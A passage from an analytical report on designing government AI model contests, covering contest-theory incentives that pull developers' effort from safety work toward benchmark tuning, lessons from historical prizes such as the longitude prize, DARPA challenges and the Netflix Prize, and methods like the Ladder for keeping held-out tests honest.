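Both models have only one kind of effort. Suppose instead that each team divides its effort between benchmark tuning, which adds 0.3 points per unit, and safety work, which adds 0.1. Every unit costs the same, and a team's chance of winning is its share of all the points. Moving one unit from safety to tuning gains a team 0.2 points at no extra cost, so it does best by spending nothing on safety. With five teams, each spends 0.16V, all of it on tuning.

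Contestants put less effort into safety here because it earns few points, which is a different problem from a noisy safety test. *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments* (Franckx, D'Amato and Brose, 2004) extends the rank-order model to several tasks with chosen weights. When contestants work on every task, the marginal cost of effort on each is proportional to that task's weight. Effort shifts from safety to the other tasks when the safety test hardly responds to safety work. Errors in the test don't cause this shift, but they make the total score noisier, which weakens the incentive to work on any of the tasks.

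*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the best-known analysis of divided effort, is about employment. It showed that rewarding one task draws effort away from another when the two compete for the same time. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on tests of basic skills spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose an employer can measure one task accurately and another not at all. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then

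value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × displacement)

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If measured work is worth 3 per unit, unmeasured work is worth 5 and displacement is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 per unit of measured work instead of 3. If displacement is 0.6, the employer should pay nothing for measured work and rely on a fixed wage. Displacement is negative when extra measured work increases unmeasured work. For example, training a model to follow instructions closely might raise its scores and also make it better at obeying safety rules. In that case, the employer should pay more than 3.

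A ministry that wants to weaken the reward for scores has to shrink the prize, or at least the gap between winning and losing. Halving every team's points would leave the ranking and the incentives unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A ministry could do something similar by funding safety staff with a fixed grant outside the contest, though it would have to check that companies didn't move those people to tuning.

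Tight budgets may harm safety less than expected. Amegashie (2018) modelled separate contests in quantity and quality, and found that a binding limit on effort reduces effort on quantity but may leave effort on quality unchanged.

Another way to protect a task is to count wins instead of points. In *Contests with multi-tasking*, Clark and Konrad (2005) model two contestants who compete on several equally important tasks, each of which works like a small Tullock contest. A contestant must win a set number of tasks to get the prize, worth V. With a single task, each contestant puts in effort of V/4. If the prize requires two wins out of three, each puts V/8 into every task, or 3V/8 in all, so total effort rises but each task gets less.

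If safety were one of the three tasks, it would get as much effort as the others, even if safety work added few points. Only relative effort matters in this model, so a low return per unit of effort affects both teams equally and cancels out. This result may not hold for South Korea's contest, where safety-related scores were close together. When teams are that close, measurement error may largely decide who wins the safety test, leaving them little reason to work for it.

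### Raising the weight on safety

The all-or-nothing result assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. In practice, a team probably finds the easy gains in its first weeks of tuning and fewer gains later. If the cost of each activity rises with the square of the effort spent on it, a team divides its effort between tuning and safety in proportion to the points each earns per unit of effort. If tuning earns 0.3 points and safety earns 0.1, a quarter of the team's effort goes to safety.

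This only works if each activity gets harder separately as engineers do more of it. If the limit is one shared pool of engineers, an hour of tuning earns three times as many points as an hour of safety work no matter how tired they are, so they spend every hour on tuning.

The effect of a higher safety weight also depends on these costs. With constant costs, doubling the weight leaves all the effort on tuning, because safety work then earns 0.2 points and tuning still earns 0.3. Once the weight has more than tripled, all the effort moves to safety. When the costs of safety work and tuning rise separately, effort shifts gradually. Doubling the weight raises safety's share from 25% to 40%, and tripling it raises the share to 50%.

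So far, only real safety work has raised the safety score. But a team can also raise it by drilling its model on the kinds of questions found in safety tests, which doesn't make the model much safer on other requests. Suppose drilling adds 0.25 points per unit of effort and real safety work adds 0.1, and the cost of each activity rises separately, as before.

| Safety weight | Benchmark tuning | Drilling for the safety test | Real safety work |
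|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| Doubled | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Tripled | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Ten times | 8% | 66% | 26% |

When contestants shift effort away from tuning, most of it goes into drilling. Real safety work can never exceed 29% of total effort, however high the weight, because a higher weight raises the return on drilling and on real work equally. To exceed that limit, the ministry would need a test on which drilling earns less.

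### A minimum standard

A safety gate excludes any team that misses a minimum level of safety and gives no credit for exceeding it. In the earlier case of constant costs, a modest increase in the safety weight achieved nothing. If the prize in that case is worth 1,000 units of effort, five equal teams each spend 160 units on tuning and expect a profit of 40. A gate that requires 3 points of safety, at 0.1 points per unit, makes each team spend another 30 units. Each team still expects a profit of 10, so it does the safety work and spends as much on tuning as before. The ministry would not have got this safety work from any safety weight below the tripled one.

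A stricter gate can drive teams away. If it requires 5 points, safety costs each team 50 units. In a field of five, each team can expect to gain only 40 before paying for safety, so one team would do better to stay out. The other four could then each expect to gain 62.5, which more than covers the cost. The same standard is therefore easier to impose late in a contest, when fewer teams are competing for the prize.

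Teams also have no reason to go much beyond the minimum. If the test were perfect, they would stop exactly at the pass mark, and a ministry that set the mark at "barely acceptable" would get barely acceptable models. Real tests have errors, so the gate also lets some unsafe models through and rejects some safe ones. Take a safe model whose true score is 74 and an unsafe one whose true score is 66:

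| Pass mark | Typical test error | Unsafe model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 points | 16% | 16% |
| 74 | 4 points | 2% | 50% |
| 70 | 2 points | 2% | 2% |

In a field of two safe and two unsafe models, the first gate would let at least one unsafe model through 29% of the time and reject at least one safe model just as often. Moving the pass mark to 74 keeps out nearly all the unsafe models but fails half the safe ones. A better remedy is to make the test four times as long, which halves the error if the questions are independent.

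However, a more accurate test can lead teams to aim for less safety. Suppose that passing is worth 200 units of effort to a team, and each extra point of true safety takes 10 units. With a typical error of 4 points, the team should aim for a true score of about 74.7 to protect itself against bad luck. With an error of 2 points, it should aim for only about 73.3. A ministry that improves its test should therefore probably raise the pass mark a little. A very poor test is worse than either, because with an error of 8 points or more, extra safety work never raises the chance of passing enough to justify the effort.

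The choice between a weight and a gate depends on what the ministry fears. A gate prevents a team from offsetting poor safety with excellent coding scores, which no ordinary weight can guarantee. A weight gives teams some reason to keep improving safety beyond the level a gate would require. A ministry could use both, by setting a gate at the lowest safety level it would accept from a winner and giving points for safety above it. Teams would still prepare specifically for the gate's test, just as they would for a weighted one.

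### Gambling near the cut

Contestants can often choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose both, and in its only equilibrium they take too much risk and put in too little effort. The rank-order formula shows why. If two equal teams both switch to methods where luck affects the results twice as much, each still wins half the time but works half as hard. Both teams are better off, while the organiser gets less work and less reliable results.

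*Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) adds an exception. Overconfident contestants, who may well include some AI founders, may take less risk than rational ones, because each believes it is the favourite and a favourite doesn't want luck to decide the result.

When a contest eliminates the lowest scorers, how much risk a team should take also depends on whether it expects to make the cut. A team that expects to finish 2 points below the cut has a 2% chance of surviving if its result typically varies by 1 point. Switching to a method whose result varies by 4 points raises that chance to 31%. For a team that expects to finish 2 points above the cut, the same switch lowers the chance from 98% to 69%.

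A model developer could gamble on an untried training method in the last few weeks, or on a late release that skips most of the safety testing. Skipping the tests frees time for tuning, and a short trial by judges will probably miss a rare failure. If the failure does appear, a team that was going to lose anyway is little worse off.

Gambling also makes it harder to pick the best team. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models strong and weak contestants who choose between a safe method and a risky one. Suppose there are two contestants, and the safe method gives a strong one a score of 3 and a weak one a score of 2. The risky method gives a weak contestant a 30% chance of scoring 4 and otherwise a score of 1. Suppose also that gambling succeeds too rarely to tempt strong contestants. A weak contestant that expects a weak rival does better with the safe method,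 but one that expects a strong rival can win only by gambling.

In this example, weak contestants start gambling once more than 40% of the pool is strong. Just below that share, the winner is strong in about 64% of contests. If the organiser recruits better entrants until half the pool is strong, that figure falls to only 60%, because strong contestants lose more often to weak ones whose gambles succeed.

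Hvide suggests giving the largest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which can support an equilibrium with low risk and high effort. A ministry trying to catch up with the world's best models could hardly use this rule. Hvide and Kristiansen point out that such schemes also give contestants a reason to discard part of their output.

### How to split the prize

An organiser can also influence effort and risk through the number of prizes. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied how to divide a fixed sum among contestants who each know only their own ability. They found that a single first prize produces the most total effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes may do better.

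A larger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the most able. A second prize mostly encourages contestants of middling ability, who are more likely to come second than first. It makes the most able try less hard, because they lose less by missing first place. Moldovanu and Sela explain that when each additional unit of effort is much harder than the last, the extra effort from the middling contestants can outweigh the reduced effort from the most able.

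Their result changes when contestants also choose their own risks. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let each contestant add any amount of luck to its output, provided the luck averages to zero. A single prize then produces the most expected effort under many kinds of costs, including rising ones. It also makes the results more variable, so an organiser that dislikes variability may prefer to split the prize.

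A ministry that cares about safety is that kind of organiser, because one model with a serious flaw can do more harm than a slightly better model does good. Kim and colleagues also report a 2022 result by Dawei Fang and Thomas Noe, in which contestants differ in ability and choose only how much risk to take. When prizes were more equal, contestants took less risk and the organiser was more likely to select the able ones.

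In the model of Kim and colleagues, the most equal arrangement is "punish-the-bottom", in which everyone but the last contestant gets the same prize. South Korea's August round was close to this, since three of the four teams received roughly equal shares of chips. According to the model, the round should have discouraged gambling more than a contest with one winner would, except perhaps by a team that expected to come last.

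These results don't show how contestants divide their effort between safety and tuning. A separate safety prize would affect that division directly, but theorists disagree about the value of separate prizes. *Why pay for jobs and not for tasks* (2019) finds that one prize for combined tasks generally works better than a prize for each, mainly because splitting the money weakens the incentive to win either. Tang and Xu (2024), in *Multiple prizes for multiple tasks*, favour separate prizes when a contestant's effort on one task affects its rivals' results. This may apply to safety work if teams share their methods, or if one company's accident damages public trust in all of them.

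### What people do in experiments

In laboratory versions of the Tullock contest, people typically spend more than the formula predicts, and sometimes more than the prize is worth. The formula that gives 0.16V is therefore a better guide to how effort changes with the number of teams than to how much a company will spend.

The evidence on divided effort fits the theory better. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. Workers offered a bonus for each piece produced more, but the quality of their work, which earned no bonus, fell. The workers were not competing with each other, so the result supports the multi-task theory rather than any particular model of contests.

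Competition may make the distortion worse. An experiment compared three kinds of incentive for one of two tasks. All three shifted effort towards the rewarded task, and competition shifted the most, because of how men divided their effort. It is uncertain whether companies behave like individual volunteers, but their engineers also have limited time and can see which work earns points.

### Rewards outside the contest

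A company usually has reasons beyond the contest's prize to make its model safe, such as protecting its reputation, sustaining sales for years and avoiding lawsuits. In the constant-cost example, a unit of tuning returns exactly its cost of 1, while a unit of safety work earns a third as many points and so returns about 0.33. If safer models bring the company more than 0.67 in later benefits for each unit of safety work, it will choose safety over tuning even though the scoring favours tuning.

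Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar effect in fast food. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, since a bonus might tempt them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, but they also owned the restaurant's future earnings, so they had a reason to protect that value. An AI company with many customers to lose is closer to the franchisee than a startup that will close unless it wins the next round, because the startup has less future business to protect.

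Outside rewards can also favour tuning. If customers choose by leaderboard rank, a higher score earns sales as well as contest points, and safety work would need a larger outside reward to compete. Legal liability depends on someone tracing the harm to the model and suing the right company, so it gives little protection against harms that are spread thinly across many users or appear years later.

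Companies with reputations to protect may also avoid the contest. Correa and Yildirim (2024) argue in *Multiple prizes in tournaments with career concerns* that contestants already under market pressure to perform will be reluctant to enter a winner-take-all competition, so the organiser has to offer several prizes to attract them. Their model is about individuals, but a large company also risks embarrassment if it loses to a startup. A winner-take-all contest might therefore deter some of the companies with the strongest reasons outside the contest to care about safety.

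The formulas also assume equal teams, but Motif was far smaller than SK Telecom. In a two-team Tullock contest where effort costs one team twice as much, the stronger team puts in 0.22V of effort and the weaker one 0.11V, compared with 0.25V each between equals. The stronger team can put in slightly less effort than it would against an equal, which might leave it some time for safety. The weaker team has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a risky shortcut may be the easiest way to improve its odds.

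## What earlier state prizes rewarded

According to contest theory, entrants will work on whatever earns points, so an organiser gets what it wants only if delivering it is the easiest way to pass the test. Governments have held such contests for three centuries. Some winners delivered what the government wanted, while others delivered little beyond what the judges measured.

### One good voyage

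In 1714 the British Parliament offered rewards for methods of finding a ship's longitude, or east-west position, at sea. It offered £20,000 for a reliable and practicable method accurate to within half a degree, and less for less accurate methods, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. A group of commissioners, the Board of Longitude, judged the entries.

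An accurate clock set to the time at home solves the problem. The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator can work out the longitude by comparing the clock with local noon. Half a degree is two minutes of time, which on a six-week voyage allows an average error of about 3 seconds a day:

120 seconds / 42 days ≈ 2.9 seconds a day

The clockmaker John Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, reached Jamaica in January 1762 with an error of five seconds. This amounted to a position error of about one mile, and the Longitude Act allowed thirty, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. But Harrison also had to show that his method was "generally practicable and useful", and the Board of Longitude doubted that one voyage was enough to do so.

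The argument was partly about the watch's rate, the amount it steadily gained or lost each day. The five seconds remained after a correction for this rate, which is fair if the navigator knows the rate before sailing and it stays the same. The Board ordered a second trial, to Barbados, and the watch passed that too. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only once there were working copies.

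Harrison took the watch apart before a panel that August. Nevil Maskelyne, the astronomer royal, later tested it at Greenwich and found it gaining nearly 20 seconds a day. Over six weeks, that would put an unsuspecting navigator 3.5 degrees out. Maskelyne concluded that dismantling the watch had changed its rate considerably. Harrison answered in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* that the demonstration had left the watch in pieces and that he had not foreseen what the Board would do next. Harrison had reason to be suspicious, because Maskelyne sat on the Board and favoured a rival method based on the moon.

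The Board was right that one success is weak evidence of reliability. A type of clock that failed on half its voyages would still pass a single trial half the time. The navy also needed watches that other makers could copy, and the Jamaica voyage had tested only the original. But Parliament added the requirement for copies after Harrison had met the stated limit, which must have discouraged other inventors. His approach did work. James Cook sailed with a copy of the watch in 1772, and Parliament gave Harrison another £8,750 in 1773.

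### Medals for farm machines

The Royal Agricultural Society of England was a chartered society, not a government body, but it ran prizes for long enough to allow a statistical study. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) matched the awards the society offered for farm technology between 1839 and 1939 with patents from the same period.

Organisers like to offer prizes in fields that are already exciting, where patents might have improved anyway. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, however, set some of its prize categories by a strict rotation, so each type of machine had its turn whether or not inventors were interested in it. The prizes attracted many more entrants and were followed by better patents, especially under the rotation. The working paper version of *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* found that medals mattered more than money.

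Some of the improvement came from inventors who had switched from other work. The working paper had ruled this out as an explanation for the gain, but the published article attributes part of the gain to it. If an AI contest similarly drew engineers away from safety work, a count of better models would not include that loss.

The study measured patents, so it doesn't show whether the winning machines worked better on farms. Its finding about medals is still useful to a ministry with little money for safety. Naming South Korea's category winners in January greatly improved their reputations, so a named award for the safest model might lead teams to do more safety work, though some of that work would be aimed only at scoring well on the test.

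### A race across the desert

The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, turned this into a race in which the prize would go to the fastest driverless vehicle to cross a stretch of desert in under ten hours. DARPA (2006) reported the results to Congress:

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 15 | 23 |
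| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Farthest distance | about 7 miles | 132 miles |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours |
| Prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, to Stanford |

Stanford's car, Stanley, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the runner-up. All but one of the vehicles that year went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

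DARPA kept the teams out of the area from July and gave them the exact route only two hours before the start. They could still practise in other deserts, and Stanford's car drove many hundreds of miles by itself beforehand. This was training on the test task, but it did no harm, because it taught the car to cross unfamiliar desert, which was the ability DARPA wanted.

In 2004 DARPA could also keep its prize money, because no entrant met the absolute standard it had set. A contest that only ranks its entrants always has a winner. South Korea's ministry had announced no minimum for safety, so it would have had to pick survivors even if every entry were unsafe.

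The race tested much less than Congress wanted. The course was closed to the public, and a crew with a remote emergency stop followed every vehicle. DARPA acknowledged that building a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, including close to people, remained a challenge. The military missed the 2015 goal. Driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities, and DARPA credits its races with helping to create the research community that made them possible. Getting there took well over a decade of further work, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the races.

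### Planted flaws and real ones

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is the closest precedent for paying AI developers for reliability. Seven teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in software, then ran them without human help for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Most were new, handmade variations on old flaws, so that language models could not have seen them in training.

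Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and 11 repairs, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25 and 12 repairs. These unplanted flaws are good evidence that the score measured something useful, since a system that could only recognise planted flaws would not have found them.

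A team earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Most it could earn | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 2 | 1 |
| A repair | 6 | 3 |
| A verdict on whether a bug report is valid | 1 | 0.5 |
| A report linking the findings on one flaw | 7 | Lower if the findings were late |

An incorrect link turned the points for a linked report into a deduction. Wrong submissions of any kind also reduced the team's whole score for that piece of software:

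multiplier = 1 − (1 − share of submissions that were accurate)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

The penalty for slowness was small enough to give teams time to check their repairs. With a six-hour limit, a repair was worth 6 points if submitted immediately and 5.5 after an hour. A team that was 80% sure of its repair could expect 4.8 points for submitting it at once. If an hour of testing would make it 90% sure, it could expect 4.95 points by waiting, even before counting the penalty for inaccuracy.

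Accuracy decided second place. Theori, a Korean-American team, would have beaten the security firm Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220 if wrong submissions had carried no penalty. It lost 16.3 points for them and came third, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Only about 32% of its repairs were accurate, compared with 79% of Trail of Bits'.

Even so, a team that was wrong half the time kept 94% of its points. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, and a programmer can reject a bad repair before using it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may have no such chance, so a contest for general models would need a much harsher penalty.

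The organisers also tested each repair against their own triggering inputs and all those that any team had found for the same flaw. Teams therefore helped test their rivals' repairs, much as cryptographers attack one another's entries in contests for encryption standards. This made it hard to pass with a repair that blocked only one known attack.

Team Atlanta won DARPA's contest mainly because its system kept running. It scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, and built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. A single basic technique could find about half the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system which applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. DARPA did not score reliability separately, but it ran the systems for six days without letting anyone fix them, so a team whose system broke down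 missed all the points it would otherwise have earned.

The automatic checks still missed many faulty repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two ordinary AI repair tools, then had people review the repairs that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some rejected repairs stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions but left the mistake that caused it. One repair to an image library prevented the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. The contest's own tests would probably have passed some repairs like these, since they also relied on running the software.

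### A target that customers outgrew

The Netflix Prize was private, but it is the clearest case of a winner that met the target without delivering much of what the organiser wanted. Netflix wanted better film recommendations, so in 2006 it offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how many stars customers would give a film. Xavier Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, called this a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate (*Big & Personal*).

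Nobody seems to have gamed the Netflix Prize's test. Teams saw their scores on one set of ratings, but their scores on a second set, which only Netflix knew, decided the prize (*Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Engineering & Science). The winning entry of 2009 had a typical error of 0.8554 stars on the first set and 0.8567 on the second, so it had hardly overfitted to the first set. The runner-up had the same error on the second set and lost because it submitted 20 minutes later.

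The winners blended hundreds of models to improve on Netflix's old system by about a tenth of a star. Customers' ratings are noisy, which limits how well anyone can predict them, and Amatriain suspects that the target was close to that limit. When Netflix tested some of the new methods, the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix did adopt two algorithms from an entry that had won an interim prize after the first year.

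Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs, when a rating was often its only sign that a customer had watched a film, to streaming. It could now see what people chose, when they watched and what they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that there were "much better ways" to help people find something to watch than predicting stars. A commentary on the result, *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, suggested asking whether the user picked the recommended film, but noted that this was difficult to measure properly. An organiser needs data on what people do when a system recommends something different, and old ratings can't supply it.

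A ministry could make the same mistake with an honest, well-hidden benchmark of something its offices seldom need.

### Rules written in advance

Prize organisers seldom know enough at the start to write good rules. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a $10 million prize for efficient cars, and compared its aims, rules and results with what economic theory and prize advocates recommend. The organisers wanted clean cars that a company could make and sell in quantity. They could measure whether a car exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon much more easily than whether it met their other aims.

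MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the organisers of a car prize began with one class of car and a single race, but had to split the field into two divisions and add two more races. Fiona Murray, who led the study, considers such changes almost inevitable. South Korea, with its "moving target", at least admits this from the start. The risk, as Harrison found, is that organisers change the rules once they can see whom the change will help.

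In economic models, a good prize also avoids wasted effort, but this contest drew 111 teams, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said they came for publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive. This makes the formulas in the last section, where the prize is the only reason to compete, less reliable. The formulas probably fit better for companies that need a government's chips to train their next model.

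Murray also found that people forget the cost of running a contest. DARPA spent $7.8 million organising its 2005 race, almost four times the prize. A ministry that spends nearly all its money on chips and relies on someone else's benchmark is spending little on evaluation, which determines whether it picks the right team.

### Which prizes get remembered

These cases are a poor sample of all prizes, because people write about the ones that produced something memorable. *Inventing Prizes*, a study of innovation awards in Britain, France and the United States, calls the case studies of the longitude prize and several other favourites historically inaccurate and potentially misleading.

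The entrants are also a self-selected group. *Prestige and Profit* examined several thousand prizes from Britain's Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with valuable inventions to sell usually patented them and ignored the prizes. A strong AI company may likewise choose to serve its customers instead of entering a national contest. Naver chose not to compete again after its disqualification, so the eventual winner may not be the country's best developer.

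Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the prizes. DARPA wrote its 2006 report for the legislators who controlled its power to award prizes, which was due to expire the next year. One of Zhang's coauthors, Taesoo Kim, belonged to Team Atlanta. The distances and scores come from official records and are still reliable, but an organiser's view of what its prize achieved deserves more caution. Even Challenge Works (2026), which runs such prizes, says that systematic evidence on whether they cause innovation is still emerging.

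### When the measure held

Prize scores were most trustworthy when the task was close to the goal itself, when failure was easy to see, and when faking success was about as hard as achieving it. A contest for general-purpose language models meets none of these conditions.

| Contest | Was the task the goal? | Was failure visible? | Was success costly to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | Nearly, but the navy also needed copies | Yes, at any port with a known position | Yes |
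| Desert race, 2005 | Only for empty desert | Yes | Yes |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Nearly | Mostly, but some bad repairs pass | Yes |
| Netflix Prize | No | Yes, for ratings | Yes |
| General-purpose language model | No, it has too many uses | Often not | Often not |

The biggest difference between these prizes and a contest for AI models is the task. A car that crosses the desert has done what the prize asked, but no single task represents everything people ask of a chatbot. The Netflix case shows that this mismatch matters even when nobody cheats. A chatbot's failures are also harder to see than a stranded car, and many harmful answers appear only when people look for them, as in red-team competitions. Contestants may also fake ability by practicing for a known benchmark, which takes far less effort than making a model better at everything.

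A ministry can get closer to these conditions by testing a narrower job. It could have each model answer a month of real tax enquiries in Korean, without letting the developers intervene, and have tax officials check the answers. Practice would then be welcome, because a model that had learned to answer tax questions would be useful to the tax office. The ministry could give 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for passing the question to a human and −4 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if

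p − 4(1 − p) > 0

which means only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. For questions where a mistake would be costly, a penalty of 19 points would raise that to 95%. A good result would justify using the model for tax enquiries, but the ministry would need another test before trusting it with medical ones.

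## Whether held-out tests stay honest

A held-out test uses questions that contestants have not seen and cannot train on. To run one on tax enquiries, a ministry would have to keep the enquiries from the developers until the models were finished. The teams would then hand over their models, and the organiser would run them all on the same enquiries. Since nobody built or chose a model with those questions in mind, each model's score should differ from its real ability on such questions only by chance.

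Held-out tests fail in three ways. The questions may leak, a team may learn about them from its scores on repeated submissions, or the hidden test may resemble a known one so closely that a team can train for it without seeing its questions.

### Luck in the choice of questions

Secrecy doesn't remove sampling error, which arises because an organiser asks 500 questions instead of every question it could have asked. If a model would get 70% of all such questions right, the typical error in its score is

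√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this and for the gap between two models. On 500 questions, the error in the gap is about 2.9 points if the models' mistakes are independent and about 1.4 if they disagree on only 10% of the questions.

Some margins in South Korea's August round were no larger than the error from the choice of questions. If each of its two benchmarks had 500 items and the models made independent mistakes, the error on each would be 2.9 points. That is worth 0.7 contest points on the AAII and 0.4 on the NIA benchmark, or about 0.8 combined. SK Telecom beat Upstage by 0.7 and Upstage beat LG by 0.9, so a different draw of questions could easily have reordered the three survivors. LG beat Motif by 3.2, nearly four times the error, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain Motif's elimination.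 These estimates are rough because the real tests had different numbers of items.

A ministry that wants to separate two models one point apart needs an error of about half a point. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, that takes 4,000 items:

0.10 / 0.005² = 4,000

### Learning a test from its scores

A contestant can learn hidden answers from scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on contests like Kaggle's, where contestants receive the test questions but not the answers. For n yes/no questions, it works like this:

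1. Fill in k answer sheets at random.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below half.
4. Answer each question with the majority answer among the remaining sheets.

A random sheet gets half the answers right, give or take about √n/2. The sheets that beat half have on average about 0.4√n extra right answers, so each of their answers is right with a probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. That is a tiny advantage, but about k/2 sheets vote on every question and their advantages add up. While k is small compared with n, the majority's score is roughly

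1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

The contestant has learned nothing about the subject and would still get half of any new questions right. Picking the best single sheet also inflates the score, but far more slowly as k grows. On a 500-item test the approximate results are:

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority of the better half | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
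| 400 | 57% | 69% | 50% |

An honest analyst can make the same mistake by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst predicting a yes/no label from 10,000 unrelated measurements. The analyst used a held-out set of 10,000 examples to help choose 500 measurements, then used the same set to score the result. The reported accuracy was over 63%, though no method could do better than 50% on new data.

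Teams in a national contest can't fill in random answer sheets if the ministry keeps the questions and runs the models itself, but they could still submit many versions of a model. If 100 versions would all get 70% right and their errors were independent, the best would score about 5 points too high on a 500-item test. ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, had this problem on a larger scale. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and had acknowledged a risk of overfitting. They used new private tasks in 2025, and the winning entry solved 24% of them. These tasks were deliberately harder, so the low score doesn't show how much earlier scores were inflated.

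### Two rules for reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells a team its new score only when it has clearly improved:

1. The organiser chooses a step, say 1 point, and keeps a record of the team's best published score.
2. The team submits a model, and the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and updates the record.
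4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score.

If a team's record is 70 and its next three models score 70.4, 69.1 and 71.6, the team sees 70, 70 and 72. Most random answer sheets fail to beat the record, so an attacker learns very little from submitting them.

Under ordinary scoring, the error in the leading score can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. The Ladder limits the error to the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever the team submits. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by ten and the second by only about 1.26. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the limit is about 21 points, ignoring constants.

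In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tried a version that automatically sets the step to the typical error in the difference between the new answers and the recorded ones. On 4,000 hidden labels, their attack badly distorted ordinary scores but changed the Ladder's scores by no more than chance would. When they reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

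A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A ministry knows who its contestants are and can give each consortium one account, a limit that is harder to enforce on a public index.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different rule, the reusable holdout, which needs an open set of questions as well as a hidden one:

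1. The organiser scores the model on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, say 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the team sees only its score on the open set.
4. If the gap is above it, the team sees its hidden score with some noise added, and the organiser takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

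A team that scores 80 on the open questions and 79 on the hidden ones sees 80, and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If its hidden score were 65, it would see something close to 65 and lose a unit of budget. The organiser can answer a very large number of requests this way, provided that the gap between the two scores rarely exceeds the threshold. In the experiment with meaningless measurements, the rule kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. In a model contest, a team that had drilled on the open questions would soon use up its budget.

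South Korea's ministry has few contestants and ranks them every six months, so it has the simpler option of scoring each model once per round and reporting nothing in between. The two rules would be more useful for practice runs, or for a public index that teams consult throughout development, but neither rule helps once a team has the test questions.

### Who can read the questions

A company that runs its own model can record every question an outsider sends it. Evaluators usually rely on contracts to prevent this. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer's screen, runs its private set on a model only if the operator promises not to keep the questions or train on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live items private but sends them to some companies under standard terms, because not every provider offers better ones.

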